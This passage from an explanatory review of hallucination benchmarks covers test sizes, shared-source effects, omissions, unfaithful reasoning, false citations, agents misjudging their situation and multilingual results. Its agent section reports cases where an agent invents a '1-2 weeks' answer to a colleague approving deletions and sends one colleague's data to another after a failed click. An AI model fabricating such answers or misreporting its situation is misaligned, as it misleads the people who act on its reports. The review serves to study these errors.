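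|---|---|---|
| Model A fabricates | 35 | 21 |
| Model A doesn't | 43 | 1,021 |

Model A fabricates on 56 questions and model B on 78. They behave alike on 1,056 questions, so the comparison depends on the 64 where only one of them fabricates. If the correlation between the two models' results were 0.3, the test would need about 1,560 questions. With no correlation, giving both models the same questions would not reduce the number needed.

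Repeated runs help more when comparing two models than when estimating a single model's rate. Giving both models the same questions removes much of the variation between questions, so the randomness in each model's answers makes up more of the variation that remains. In one of Miller's examples, which uses invented but plausible assumptions about how much the answers vary, a test of 198 questions can reliably detect a difference of 13.2 points if each model answers each question once, and 7.5 points if each answers ten times.

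A benchmark can allow these comparisons by publishing each model's score on every question. Most leaderboards publish only averages, so readers have to treat the models as if they had answered different questions. Once Roig releases RIKER's raw answers, anyone could compare its models question by question.

### Questions that share a document

Different questions can also overlap in what they measure. If a benchmark has ten questions about one confusing contract, a model that misunderstands the contract may get all ten wrong. The design effect applies again, with *m* as the number of questions per document.

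Miller measured the effect on existing tests with Anthropic's models. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, the standard error tripled once the calculation allowed for shared passages. Since precision grows with the square root of the number of questions, DROP was about as precise as a test with a ninth as many independent questions. On another reading test, RACE-H, the standard error rose by 10%.

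Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, checked whether the design effect predicts real results. One of the tests was GSM-Symbolic, which generates many versions of a school mathematics problem from a template by changing details such as the numbers. Qiu repeatedly drew sets of 100 problems and measured how much a small model's score varied between sets. The standard deviation was 2.7 points when every problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when each set had ten versions from each of ten templates. In the second case, the same model's scores on two sets could easily differ by ten points.

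The correlation between questions from the same source, ρ, was 0.74 for GSM-Symbolic. It was typically less than 0.04 for SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming tasks from 12 software projects. Even a low correlation matters when many questions come from each source. In SWE-bench Verified, 40 tasks from two projects gave only about as much information as 26 tasks chosen at random.

RIKER's absent-fact questions probably fall between these cases, although nobody seems to have measured this. Its leases come from a limited number of templates, and the first 32K collection contained only ten leases. Even with hundreds of questions about clauses missing from those leases, the result would still depend on ten documents. Generating several new collections and asking some questions about each would give more information for the same number of answers.

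Qiu also found that a test score's uncertainty can't be estimated from the test alone when it has very few sources. One common method resamples whole sources and measures how much the score changes. When all 40 programming tasks came from one project, this method's 95% intervals never contained the true score, because there was no second project to compare. Qiu therefore suggests estimating ρ from earlier results or a pilot study with at least 15 sources.

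### Small subgroups

A benchmark can be large enough overall and still have too few questions of the type that matters. LongMemEval has 500 questions, but only 30 test abstention. A memory system that answered all 30 correctly could still have a true error rate of up to about 10% on such questions.

Splitting RIKER's absent-fact questions causes the same problem. A reader might want a separate rate for questions about people who appear in no document. If these questions made up five of the 11 in the first 32K test, a measured rate of zero would be compatible with a true rate of up to 45%.

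Bowyer and colleagues argue that researchers should calculate uncertainty separately for each sub-task, because the total size of a benchmark doesn't determine how precise the score on each sub-task is. Looking at many subgroups also produces false discoveries. If researchers compare two equally good models in 20 independent categories at the usual 5% threshold, there is a 64% chance that at least one category will show a "significant" difference. A surprising result in one category is therefore a reason to write new questions of that type and test again.

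### Reporting the best of several rates

The best-case rates in the March study tend to be too low, because each is the lowest of several measurements.

Suppose temperature has no effect and a model's true rate is 7% at all four settings. If each measured rate has an independent random error with a standard deviation of one point, the lowest of the four will average about 6%. With eight settings, such as four temperatures on two kinds of hardware, the lowest will average about 5.6%. A model that Roig tested on more machines had more chances of a low result, so this downward bias can also distort comparisons between models.

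The size of this bias in the March study is unknown. One clue is that Roig ran Qwen3 235B on the same questions at temperature zero on two servers with the same type of Nvidia chip, and got fabrication rates of 24.01% and 21.63%. The rate can therefore differ by more than two points even when the temperature, type of chip and test are the same.

For GLM 4.5, the bias is probably small in absolute terms. Three tables in the paper give its fabrication rate at 32K as 1.88%, 1.29% and 1.19%, or 19, 13 and 12 fabrications in 1,008 answers. The 1.88% comes from the setting with the best overall accuracy and the 1.19% from the setting with the fewest fabrications. The 1.29% is also described as coming from the setting with the best overall accuracy, but it doesn't seem to match that description. The seven-answer difference between the highest and lowest counts hardly matters to a buyer, but it makes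 the lowest rate more than a third lower than the highest.

A researcher can avoid the bias by choosing the temperature on one set of questions and reporting the rate on another. RIKER is well suited to this because it can easily generate a second set.

### RIKER's own stability checks

Roig checked in two ways how much the results depend on the particular documents and questions. In one, he generated three more 128K collections and asked four models 301 questions about each collection.

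| Model | Overall accuracy on the four collections |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 82.9–84.4% |
| GLM 4.5 | 83.0–84.4% |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 78.9–81.4% |
| Granite 4 Small | 33.8–39.9% |

These ranges are narrow for the better models, and Roig concludes that RIKER measures the models' abilities and not quirks of one collection. That is fair for overall accuracy, but he reports no fabrication rates for the new collections. Only about a tenth of the questions concern absent facts, so a model's fabrication rate could change by ten points while its overall accuracy changed by one.

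The second check did measure fabrication. Ten models answered four sets of questions about one collection, eight times each, and every set had 150 questions about absent facts. The prompt length is given as 32K tokens in the paper's table of experiments but 128K in its text.

| Model | Fabrication rate on the four sets | Average |
|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 1.2–2.7% | 2.1% |
| Qwen3 235B | 11.2–18.5% | 15.5% |
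| Qwen3 Next 80B | 18.0–21.7% | 19.9% |
| Granite 4 Small | 54.2–54.9% | 54.5% |

If each set were a random sample of questions and ρ were 0.8, the four results would typically span about 5.5 points for a model with a rate of 15%, and nearly eight points for one with a rate of 55%. Qwen3 235B's results varied more than that, but most models' results varied less, and Granite's hardly varied. Either 0.8 is too pessimistic for most of these models, or the four sets are more alike than random samples would be. The second explanation is plausible because all four contain the same types of question about the same documents. Because the sets share documents, the check can't show how much the rates would change with new ones.

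This test also makes Qwen3 Next's results harder to explain. Its average of 19.9% on 600 absent-fact questions is just compatible with the 40.9% it scored on 11, but not with the March rates of 7.04% at 32K and 7.99% at 128K, whichever prompt length the second check used. Choosing the best setting might account for a point or two of the difference, but not for 12. Something else must have changed between the studies, perhaps the documents, the mix of questions or the software that served the model. GLM 4.5's rates are consistent across all the larger tests, so whatever changed didn't affect every model equally.

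### The sizes of the main benchmarks

The table shows how precisely each benchmark could measure a rate of 5% if all its questions were independent. For benchmarks that include both answerable and absent-fact questions, it counts only the absent-fact ones. The intervals use the Wilson formula and don't account for grading errors.

| Benchmark | What the rate is a share of | Number | 95% interval at a rate of 5% |
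|---|---|---|---|
| RIKER, first study, 32K | Absent-fact questions | About 11 | 0.6–33% |
| LongMemEval | Abstention questions | 30 | 1.2–19% |
| RIKER, March 2026, 32K | Absent-fact questions | About 126 | 2.4–10.3% |
| HALC-Bench | Claims about absent metrics | 204 | 2.8–8.9% |
| RIKER, four question sets together | Absent-fact questions | 600 | 3.5–7.0% |
| HaluMem | Absent-fact questions | 828 | 3.7–6.7% |
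| FACTS Grounding | Answers to all requests | 1,719 | 4.1–6.1% |
| FaithEval, unanswerable task | Absent-fact questions | About 2,400 | 4.2–5.9% |
| PFaithBench | Questions with the key fact removed | 3,344 | 4.3–5.8% |
| Vectara, newer edition | Summaries | 7,731 | 4.5–5.5% |

The first two rows are approximate, since a model can't fabricate on exactly 5% of 11 or 30 questions.

Only FaithEval, PFaithBench and Vectara's leaderboard have enough items to distinguish error rates of 5% and 7% with 80% power when two models' answers are not matched question by question. If the answers are matched and the correlation between the models is 0.5, FACTS Grounding has enough too. But Vectara's leaderboard and FACTS Grounding count misreadings as well as fabrications, so their greater precision applies to a broader kind of error.

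Some of the intervals are also too narrow because the questions share sources. HALC-Bench's 204 claims concern only 14 earnings calls, and HaluMem's 828 absent-fact questions concern 20 virtual users, or about 41 each. If ρ, the correlation between items from the same source, were just 0.05, HALC-Bench's claims would be equivalent to about 120 independent ones and HaluMem's questions to about 270. Adding users to HaluMem could therefore improve precision more than adding questions about the same 20.

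## Which forms of fabrication the tests detect and which they miss

A benchmark can't detect an error that its tasks give a model no chance to make, even if it has thousands of questions and a perfect grader. RIKER, for example, can't detect false citations because it doesn't ask for citations. The table shows which of the four main test designs can detect each of nine forms of error. It assumes that the grader is always right, so "detected" means only that the design gives a grader what it needs to identify the error.

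| Error, with an example about the lease | Synthetic documents | Altered passages | Graded long answers | Memory tests | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented entity: "Ann Cole is the guarantor" (there is none) | Detected | Detected | Detected | Detected | Absent-fact questions expose it, and so does checking every sentence of a long answer. |
| Invented attribute: a $300 pet deposit | Partly | Detected | Detected | Detected | In a large collection, the figure may come from another lease. |
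| Contradiction: a rent of $1,580 | Detected | Detected | Detected | Detected | Every design marks it wrong, though many scores combine it with fabrication. |
| Facts merged from two documents: the neighbour's pet deposit | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | It counts as an error, but the score doesn't show that merging caused it. |
| True but unsupported: the real deposit, from house rules the model never received | Missed | Detected | Detected | Missed | The model can't know anything true about invented landlords or users from elsewhere. |
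| Omission: the rent without the due date | Partly | Missed | Partly | Detected | A question about one fact leaves nothing to omit, and FACTS Grounding rejects only evasive answers. |
| Unsupported reasoning step | Missed | Missed | Partly | Missed | Graders check reasoning only if it is part of the answer. |
| False citation: "Clause 14 sets a pet deposit" | Missed | Missed | Partly | Missed | The tests don't ask for citations, though a judge may notice a false one. |
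| False belief about an agent's situation: "I have emailed the landlord" (the email failed) | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed | The models answer questions and take no actions. |

Most of the gaps are in the lower half, and researchers have built separate benchmarks for each of those errors.

### Omissions in long answers

To measure omissions, a benchmark needs a list of the facts that a good answer would contain. Santillana (2026), in *Precision Is Not Faithfulness*, wrote rules that produce such a list for each strategic decision in Formula 1 racing from public timing data, which record every lap and tyre change. For an undercut, in which a driver changes tyres before a rival to gain time on the fresh set, the facts are the laps on which the two drivers pitted, the move and its outcome, and the time gained.

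The benchmark has 7,253 decisions from 157 races, with prompts in English, Spanish and Portuguese. Each prompt gives the model the race data and asks it to explain a decision using only those data. A language model then breaks the explanation into claims, and a program checks each claim against the data.

Santillana reports precision, the share of a model's claims that the data support, alongside fact recall. F1 combines the two, as in HaluMem, and is high only when both are high.

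Most faithfulness scores for long answers measure precision, which a model can maximize by saying little. If ten facts matter and a model correctly states one of them and nothing else, its precision is 100%, its recall is 10% and its F1 is 18%.

Santillana tested six commercial and open models on a sample of 207 decisions. The Portuguese results show the largest change in ranking.

| Model | Precision | Fact recall | F1 | Claims per answer |
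|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 0.887 | 0.462 | 0.608 | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.886 | 0.511 | 0.648 | 5.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.855 | 0.495 | 0.627 | 6.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.855 | 0.483 | 0.617 | 4.6 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.850 | 0.493 | 0.624 | 5.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.815 | 0.844 | 0.829 | 11.7 |

In Portuguese, Grok 4.3 ranks first of the six models by precision and last by F1, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 is the reverse. Grok's advantage in precision over GPT-5.5 amounts to about one claim. The paper's summary leads with Grok's score of 0.46, but the result doesn't hold in English, where Grok found 84% of the relevant facts and had the highest F1.

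Claude's result is better supported because it also went from last by precision to first by F1 in Spanish. In English, DeepSeek rose from last to third. But a filter on the hosting platform blocked about a third of the English prompts for Grok and DeepSeek, so their English scores are based on fewer decisions than the other models' scores.

F1 has its own bias because it weights precision and recall equally. In Portuguese, Claude made about 2.2 unsupported claims per answer and Grok about 0.5. A fan who wants the full story of a race might accept Claude's extra unsupported claims, but a tenant who will act on every line of a lease summary might prefer Grok's shorter answer. Santillana publishes both precision and recall, so readers can decide which matters more to them.

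To test whether the models left facts out only because nobody asked for them, Santillana tried a prompt that told five of the models to state every fact the data support. Average recall in English fell from 0.60 to 0.47, and Grok's fell from 0.84 to 0.27. A scoring fault may explain the drop, since asking for every fact is unlikely to make a model mention only a third as many. Santillana reports that failed extractions can count as zero when the service that extracts claims is overloaded, and that this fault briefly reversed a ranking in another run. The experiment therefore needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

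The main finding also held for weather forecasts, where each record lists a few facts such as temperature, wind and chance of rain. In English, DeepSeek had the lowest precision of five models (0.86) but the highest recall (0.85, against about 0.5 for the others).

Even a complete list of facts covers only the types of fact that its designer included. In one case, the data named two drivers and recorded that one of them was protecting a teammate, without naming the teammate. A model called the teammate "Verstappen" and credited him with a swing in the title fight. Neither detail was in the data. The scoring program had no category for teammates or championship consequences, so it never extracted those claims, and the answer got a perfect score. The model had invented an entity, which is among the easiest errors to detect when a question asks about it directly.

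Models can also learn the list of facts that the program looks for. Santillana trained several small models on explanations generated from templates that state exactly those facts, and even one with a billion parameters reached an F1 of 0.98, well above every commercial model. Santillana acknowledges that the small models may only be imitating the templates and that the real test would be explanations in another form.

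### Reasoning steps that the source doesn't support

Reasoning models often write hundreds of words before they answer, and most benchmarks don't check those words. Pham and colleagues built GRACE from the reasoning of ten models, with people checking each step. Its questions come from four sources. Some of these have questions that need facts from several encyclopedia passages, and the others are logic exams in which everything follows from one short text.

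The team had a language model criticize tens of thousands of steps in its own words, grouped the criticisms by similarity and merged the groups by hand into eight categories of error.

| Questions about several passages | Logic exams |
|---|---|
| A claim with no support in any passage | A conclusion stronger than the premises allow |
| A contradiction of a passage | A misreading of what the argument claims |
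| A fact attached to the wrong person or thing | A reversed cause or condition |
| Evidence overlooked, or called missing when it is present | A stated rule ignored |

The third category in the left column is the merged fact from the opening table, such as attributing the neighbour's pet deposit to this lease. Other benchmarks count merged facts as errors but rarely identify them as merged. Unsupported claims were the most common error on questions about several passages, at 46% of the unfaithful steps.

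The two annotators of each trace worked separately and agreed closely on whether steps were faithful, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.82 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), so people can apply the standard fairly consistently, even on the difficult traces the team selected for the test. Models do less well. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had an F1 of 81 out of 100 for finding unfaithful steps and 72 for naming the type of error. Llama 3.1 8B scored 46 and 27.

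About half of the traces with an unfaithful step still reached the right answer. Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, tested whether such steps matter, using small reasoning models that answered questions about news articles. A judge model rated 67.4% of the answers from a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 as faithful to the article, but only 6% of the DeepSeek model's chains of reasoning had no unfaithful sentence.

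The 6% understates how faithful the reasoning is, because one unfaithful sentence fails a whole chain and many of the sentences had little to do with the answer. When the team kept only the sentences that the answer depended on, 39% of the chains were fully faithful, still well below the 67.4% for answers.

Nie and colleagues then took cases with a correct answer but an unfaithful step, and had GPT-5.2 write five new questions about the mistaken step in each. For each case, they kept the question that caused the most errors. The small model gave unfaithful answers to 59% of the questions they kept, which is therefore close to a worst case. Even so, the experiment shows that many of these steps were real misunderstandings of the article that the first question had not exposed.

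Training that rewards only the final answer can make the steps leading to it less faithful. When Pham and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model this way, its score on questions about several passages rose from 17.7 to 39.1, but the average faithfulness of its steps fell from 67.7% to 63.6%. With an added reward for faithful steps, the score rose to 40.1 and faithfulness to 74.6%. A 4-billion-parameter version kept its faithfulness even when only its answers were rewarded.

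These tests compare what the model writes with the source, so they can't show whether the model reached its answer by the reasoning it wrote, which is a separate research question. For example, a model could guess the rent in a lease and still write reasoning in which every step matches the lease.

### Citations that exist but don't support the claim

A citation can be wrong because the cited work doesn't exist or because the work doesn't contain the claim. Readers can catch the first error by looking up the title, but they have to read the work to catch the second.

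*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) measures the two separately. It has 950 opening questions about legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. Another language model writes a follow-up question after each of the first two answers, so every conversation has three turns.

HalluHard requires models to choose their own sources, from memory or with web search, and to cite one for each factual claim. Although it doesn't supply the facts, it is relevant here because it covers cases where a model cites a real source for something the source doesn't say. A system that answers from a company's documents can make the same mistake when it cites a clause.

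The grader extracts claims from each answer, searches for the cited source and reads its full text, including PDFs. It gives each programming answer a single verdict on whether it contains invented packages or functions. On about 120 claims, the grader agreed with two human annotators 97% of the time on whether the source existed and 88% of the time on whether it supported the claim. The annotators needed around ten hours to check those claims because they had to understand the papers first.

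For Claude Opus 4.5 on research questions, web search cut the share of claims with a missing or wrong source from 38.6% to 7.0%. The share of claims that their source did not support fell from 83.9% to 29.5%. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* reported that this share fell "much less", which is true in proportion (65% against 82%), but it fell more in percentage points.

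The two figures are awkward to compare because they overlap. A source that doesn't exist can't support a claim, so the second figure includes most of the claims in the first. Subtracting the missing sources from the total error rate leaves the claims whose source exists but doesn't support them.

| Model, research questions | Source missing or wrong | Real source, claim unsupported | All failed claims |
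|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 45.4% | 84.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, web search | 7.0% | 22.6% | 29.6% |
| GPT-5.2 thinking | 28.1% | 47.2% | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.2 thinking, web search | 6.4% | 46.2% | 52.6% |

Web search nearly eliminated nonexistent references for both models. It halved the subtler error for Claude but barely changed it for GPT-5.2. Checking only whether GPT-5.2's references existed would therefore have shown a large improvement while missing most of the remaining errors.

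Fan and colleagues suggest that the models differ because Claude cited more encyclopedias and GPT-5.2 more research papers. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from the search results. Claude may therefore have done better by choosing sources it could read, which is sensible but doesn't show that it reads papers more accurately.

Over all four subjects, the February 2026 results were as follows. They describe models released by early 2026.

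| Model | Average hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, web search | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.2 thinking, web search | 38.2% |
| GPT-5.2 thinking | 53.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61.9% |
| GPT-5 thinking | 64.8% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 76.8% |
| Kimi K2 thinking | 80.1% |
| GPT-5 nano | 85.1% |

HalluHard calculates its rates per claim, except in programming, where it calculates them per answer. It grades at most five randomly chosen claims from each answer, which keeps the cost down and stops long answers from dominating the results. But this makes it a test of precision, so a model's score would not drop if it left out half of a medical guideline.

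Testing over three turns also detects repeated errors, which single questions can't. On the subjects that require citations, error rates rose as conversations went on, and between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references from the first turn appeared again later. Each model's input includes the whole conversation, including anything the model made up earlier. In programming, the error rate fell over the three turns, probably because the follow-up questions became narrower.

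### Agents that misjudge their situation

An agent is a language model that acts, for example by clicking buttons, sending messages or editing files. The facts supplied to it are its instructions, the record of what it has done and what is on the screen. *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a study from the University of California, Berkeley, sorts unfaithful actions by which of these three the agent ignored.

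In one case, an agent has to send messages about invalid passwords to two colleagues. It messages Mike Chen, then clicks to open a chat with Mark Johnson, but the click fails and the screen still shows the chat with Mike. The agent carries on as if it had switched and sends Mark's information to Mike.

Another agent asks a colleague, Sarah, to approve the deletion of some repositories. When she asks a question that its instructions and history don't answer, the agent replies "1-2 weeks". This is the same kind of fabrication as in the pet deposit example, except that Sarah may make a decision based on the invented estimate.

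Agents are hard to test because small differences early in a task lead to different situations later. The Berkeley team ran agents in six existing test environments and saved everything the agent could see at moments when it was likely to go wrong. They then gave each model the same saved situations and asked for its next action in each. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote variations on some of the situations and judged each action as faithful, hallucinated or incomplete. An action was incomplete if the agent neither invented anything nor recognized the problem.

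| Situation | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| The goal is impossible | 59.3% | 45.7% |
| The last action didn't have the expected effect | 38.5% | 20.5% |
| The instructions are unclear or misleading | 34.8% | 20.3% |
| The history contains repeated failed actions | 34.5% | 32.5% |
| Someone asks a question the agent can't answer | 32.3% | 37.1% |
| The history contains an error message | 31.1% | 18.5% |
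| A pop-up appears | 0.0% | 15.0% |
| Overall hallucination rate | 33.9% | 29.0% |

These rates come from moments chosen because agents tend to fail there, so they don't show how often an agent fails in ordinary use. The models are also from 2024 and 2025. The differences between situations are more useful than the totals. GPT-4o ignored every pop-up but made up a way to proceed on more than half of the impossible tasks, for instance by clicking a button that wasn't there.

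The judge, o4-mini, matched human labels on 76% of 160 actions, so the five-point difference between the two models could be an artefact of the grading. Frozen situations also stop after one action, so the benchmark would record the same failure whether or not an agent that wrote in the wrong chat noticed and apologized in the next step.

Adding this kind of test to the others would take little new theory, because the frozen screen serves as the source and "I can't do this" as the abstention. But each impossible situation would need to be paired with a possible one, as with absent-fact questions.

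### Languages other than English

Nearly all the benchmarks in this field are in English. Thoresen and Smart built a multilingual one, MultiWikiQHalluA, from questions about Wikipedia articles whose answers appear word for word in the text. They had GPT-5 mini rewrite correct answers in 215 languages to include false details, then used the resulting data to train classifiers for 30 European languages. They have published model results for four languages. The table gives the share of answers in which the classifier flagged at least one token.

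| Model | English | German | Danish | Icelandic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 7% | 17% | 52% | 60% |
| Qwen3-14B | 2% | 4% | 12% | 26% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 3% | 6% | 13% | 27% |
| Cogito 32B | 1% | 6% | 9% | 18% |
| Cogito 70B | 3% | 6% | 8% | 19% |

Every model fabricated most often in Icelandic, at about 6 to 18 times its English rate. A model's English score is therefore a poor guide to its performance in Icelandic.

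Part of the gap may come from the measurement. Models split words from less common languages into more tokens, which gives the classifier more chances to flag something in the same sentence. False alarms may add to the gap, but they are a poor explanation for the difference between German and Danish, since the two classifiers were almost equally accurate on test data (89.5% and 89.6% of tokens). There is no comparable published figure for Icelandic, so it is unclear how much of its rate is real. All of these accuracies were measured on errors that GPT-5 mini wrote on purpose, which may differ from the mistakes models make by accident.

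*Halluverse-M^3* (2026) inserts exactly one unsupported statement into a human-verified answer or summary, in several languages, and tests whether a detector can identify the type of error. Having a single known error makes the correct label clear, but real answers may contain no errors or several.

The Formula 1 results point to a different language effect. DeepSeek's fact recall fell from 0.76 in English to 0.50 in Portuguese, while its precision rose slightly, from 0.82 to 0.86. A test that checked only whether claims were supported would have scored DeepSeek slightly higher in Portuguese. Claude covered more facts in Portuguese than in English, so the drop in recall isn't inevitable.

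For Chinese-language text, HKU Business School's *Beware AI's Tall Tales* covers 37 Chinese and American models and ranks two versions of GPT-5 first, with the Claude 4 Opus series close behind. It counts errors about the world as well as errors about supplied text. A bank that wants a model to read Chinese contracts would need a separate score for errors about supplied text.

### Limits that no score removes

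Every benchmark here treats the source as correct, or at least as the standard for judging answers. In the earlier example, where a letter had raised the rent, a better model would still give the outdated figure from the lease. Only someone who maintains the documents can fix this, and a fabrication rate of zero might even discourage them from looking for such errors. Benchmarks that include contradictory documents, such as FaithEval, help only when the model receives both versions.

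Whether a source supports a claim can also be a matter of judgment. Suppose a lease requires the tenant to "return the premises clean" and a model explains that the tenant must clean the oven. Most readers would probably accept this. If the model wrote that the tenant must have the carpets professionally cleaned, some would accept it and others would call it an invention. The two annotators in the HalluHard study disagreed on 7.5% of verdicts about support, even after reading the papers. For some of these cases, more careful instructions could produce agreement only by stipulating an answer.

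Test questions may also differ from the ones users ask. Pham and colleagues discarded 65% of the questions from one logic exam and 52% from another because the answers didn't follow from the passage alone. They needed to do this to define a faithful step, but users do ask such questions, for example what a clause would mean if the law changed or whether the rent is fair.

A small experiment in HalluHard shows how much the choice of questions can affect a test's results. Fan and colleagues asked models 350 short questions about artworks and research papers, some invented and others real but obscure. The models often abstained on the invented items and guessed more often about the obscure ones. The researchers suspect that a model has seen just enough about an obscure paper to attempt an answer.

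This test measured memory and supplied no documents, so the result may not apply to absent-fact questions about supplied text. If it does, benchmarks that ask about invented people would be too easy. RIKER's tenants are fictional and don't appear in training data, but a real company's staff will ask about customers and products that the model has seen some information about. A company can check this by writing absent-fact questions about its own best-known products and comparing the results with those for made-up ones.

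### Why rankings disagree

In late 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro was near the top of some hallucination rankings and much lower in others. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* lists the model's scores on the separate parts of the FACTS suite, two of which illustrate this variation.

| Test | What the model receives | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
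|---|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS Parametric | A factual question and no documents | 76.4% | 55.8% | 30.6% |
| FACTS Grounding | A document and a request about it | 69.0% | 69.6% | 62.1% |

Gemini was 20 points ahead of GPT-5 on questions answered from memory, but the two were level when the prompt included a document. Gemini ranked outside the top 25 on Vectara's summarization leaderboard.

These results are consistent with each other because the first test rewards a model for knowing facts, while the other two reward it for leaving out anything the document doesn't state. Suppose an article reports a swimmer's gold medal but not her time, which the model remembers correctly. The model gains a point if it gives the time when asked without the article, but loses one if it adds the time to a summary of the article. The published scores don't show how many of Gemini's failures were of this kind,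 but ranking first on the first test doesn't make a high rank on the others likely.

Fan and colleagues go further and argue that a test with supplied documents is "tightly entangled with instruction-following ability", because a model can fail by ignoring the instruction to use only the document. They conclude that such a test may not cleanly measure a tendency to hallucinate. They have a point about the cause of some errors, but a tenant who asks about a pet deposit gets the same invented $300 whether the model ignored the instruction or couldn't tell what the lease contained.

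Results can disagree this much even within a single benchmark. *HalluWorld* (2026) compares models' statements with a fully specified artificial world and reports separate hallucination rates for its 12 hardest combinations of task level and text format. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, both with thinking, have nearly the same average rates, at 17.1% and 17.8%. But on individual combinations, GPT-5.5's rate ranges from 0% to 37.5% and Claude's from 0% to 46.1%, and each model does better than the other on several. OpenAI's older o3 has the lowest average, 15.5%, though it scored only 36.2% on FACTS Grounding in December 2025.
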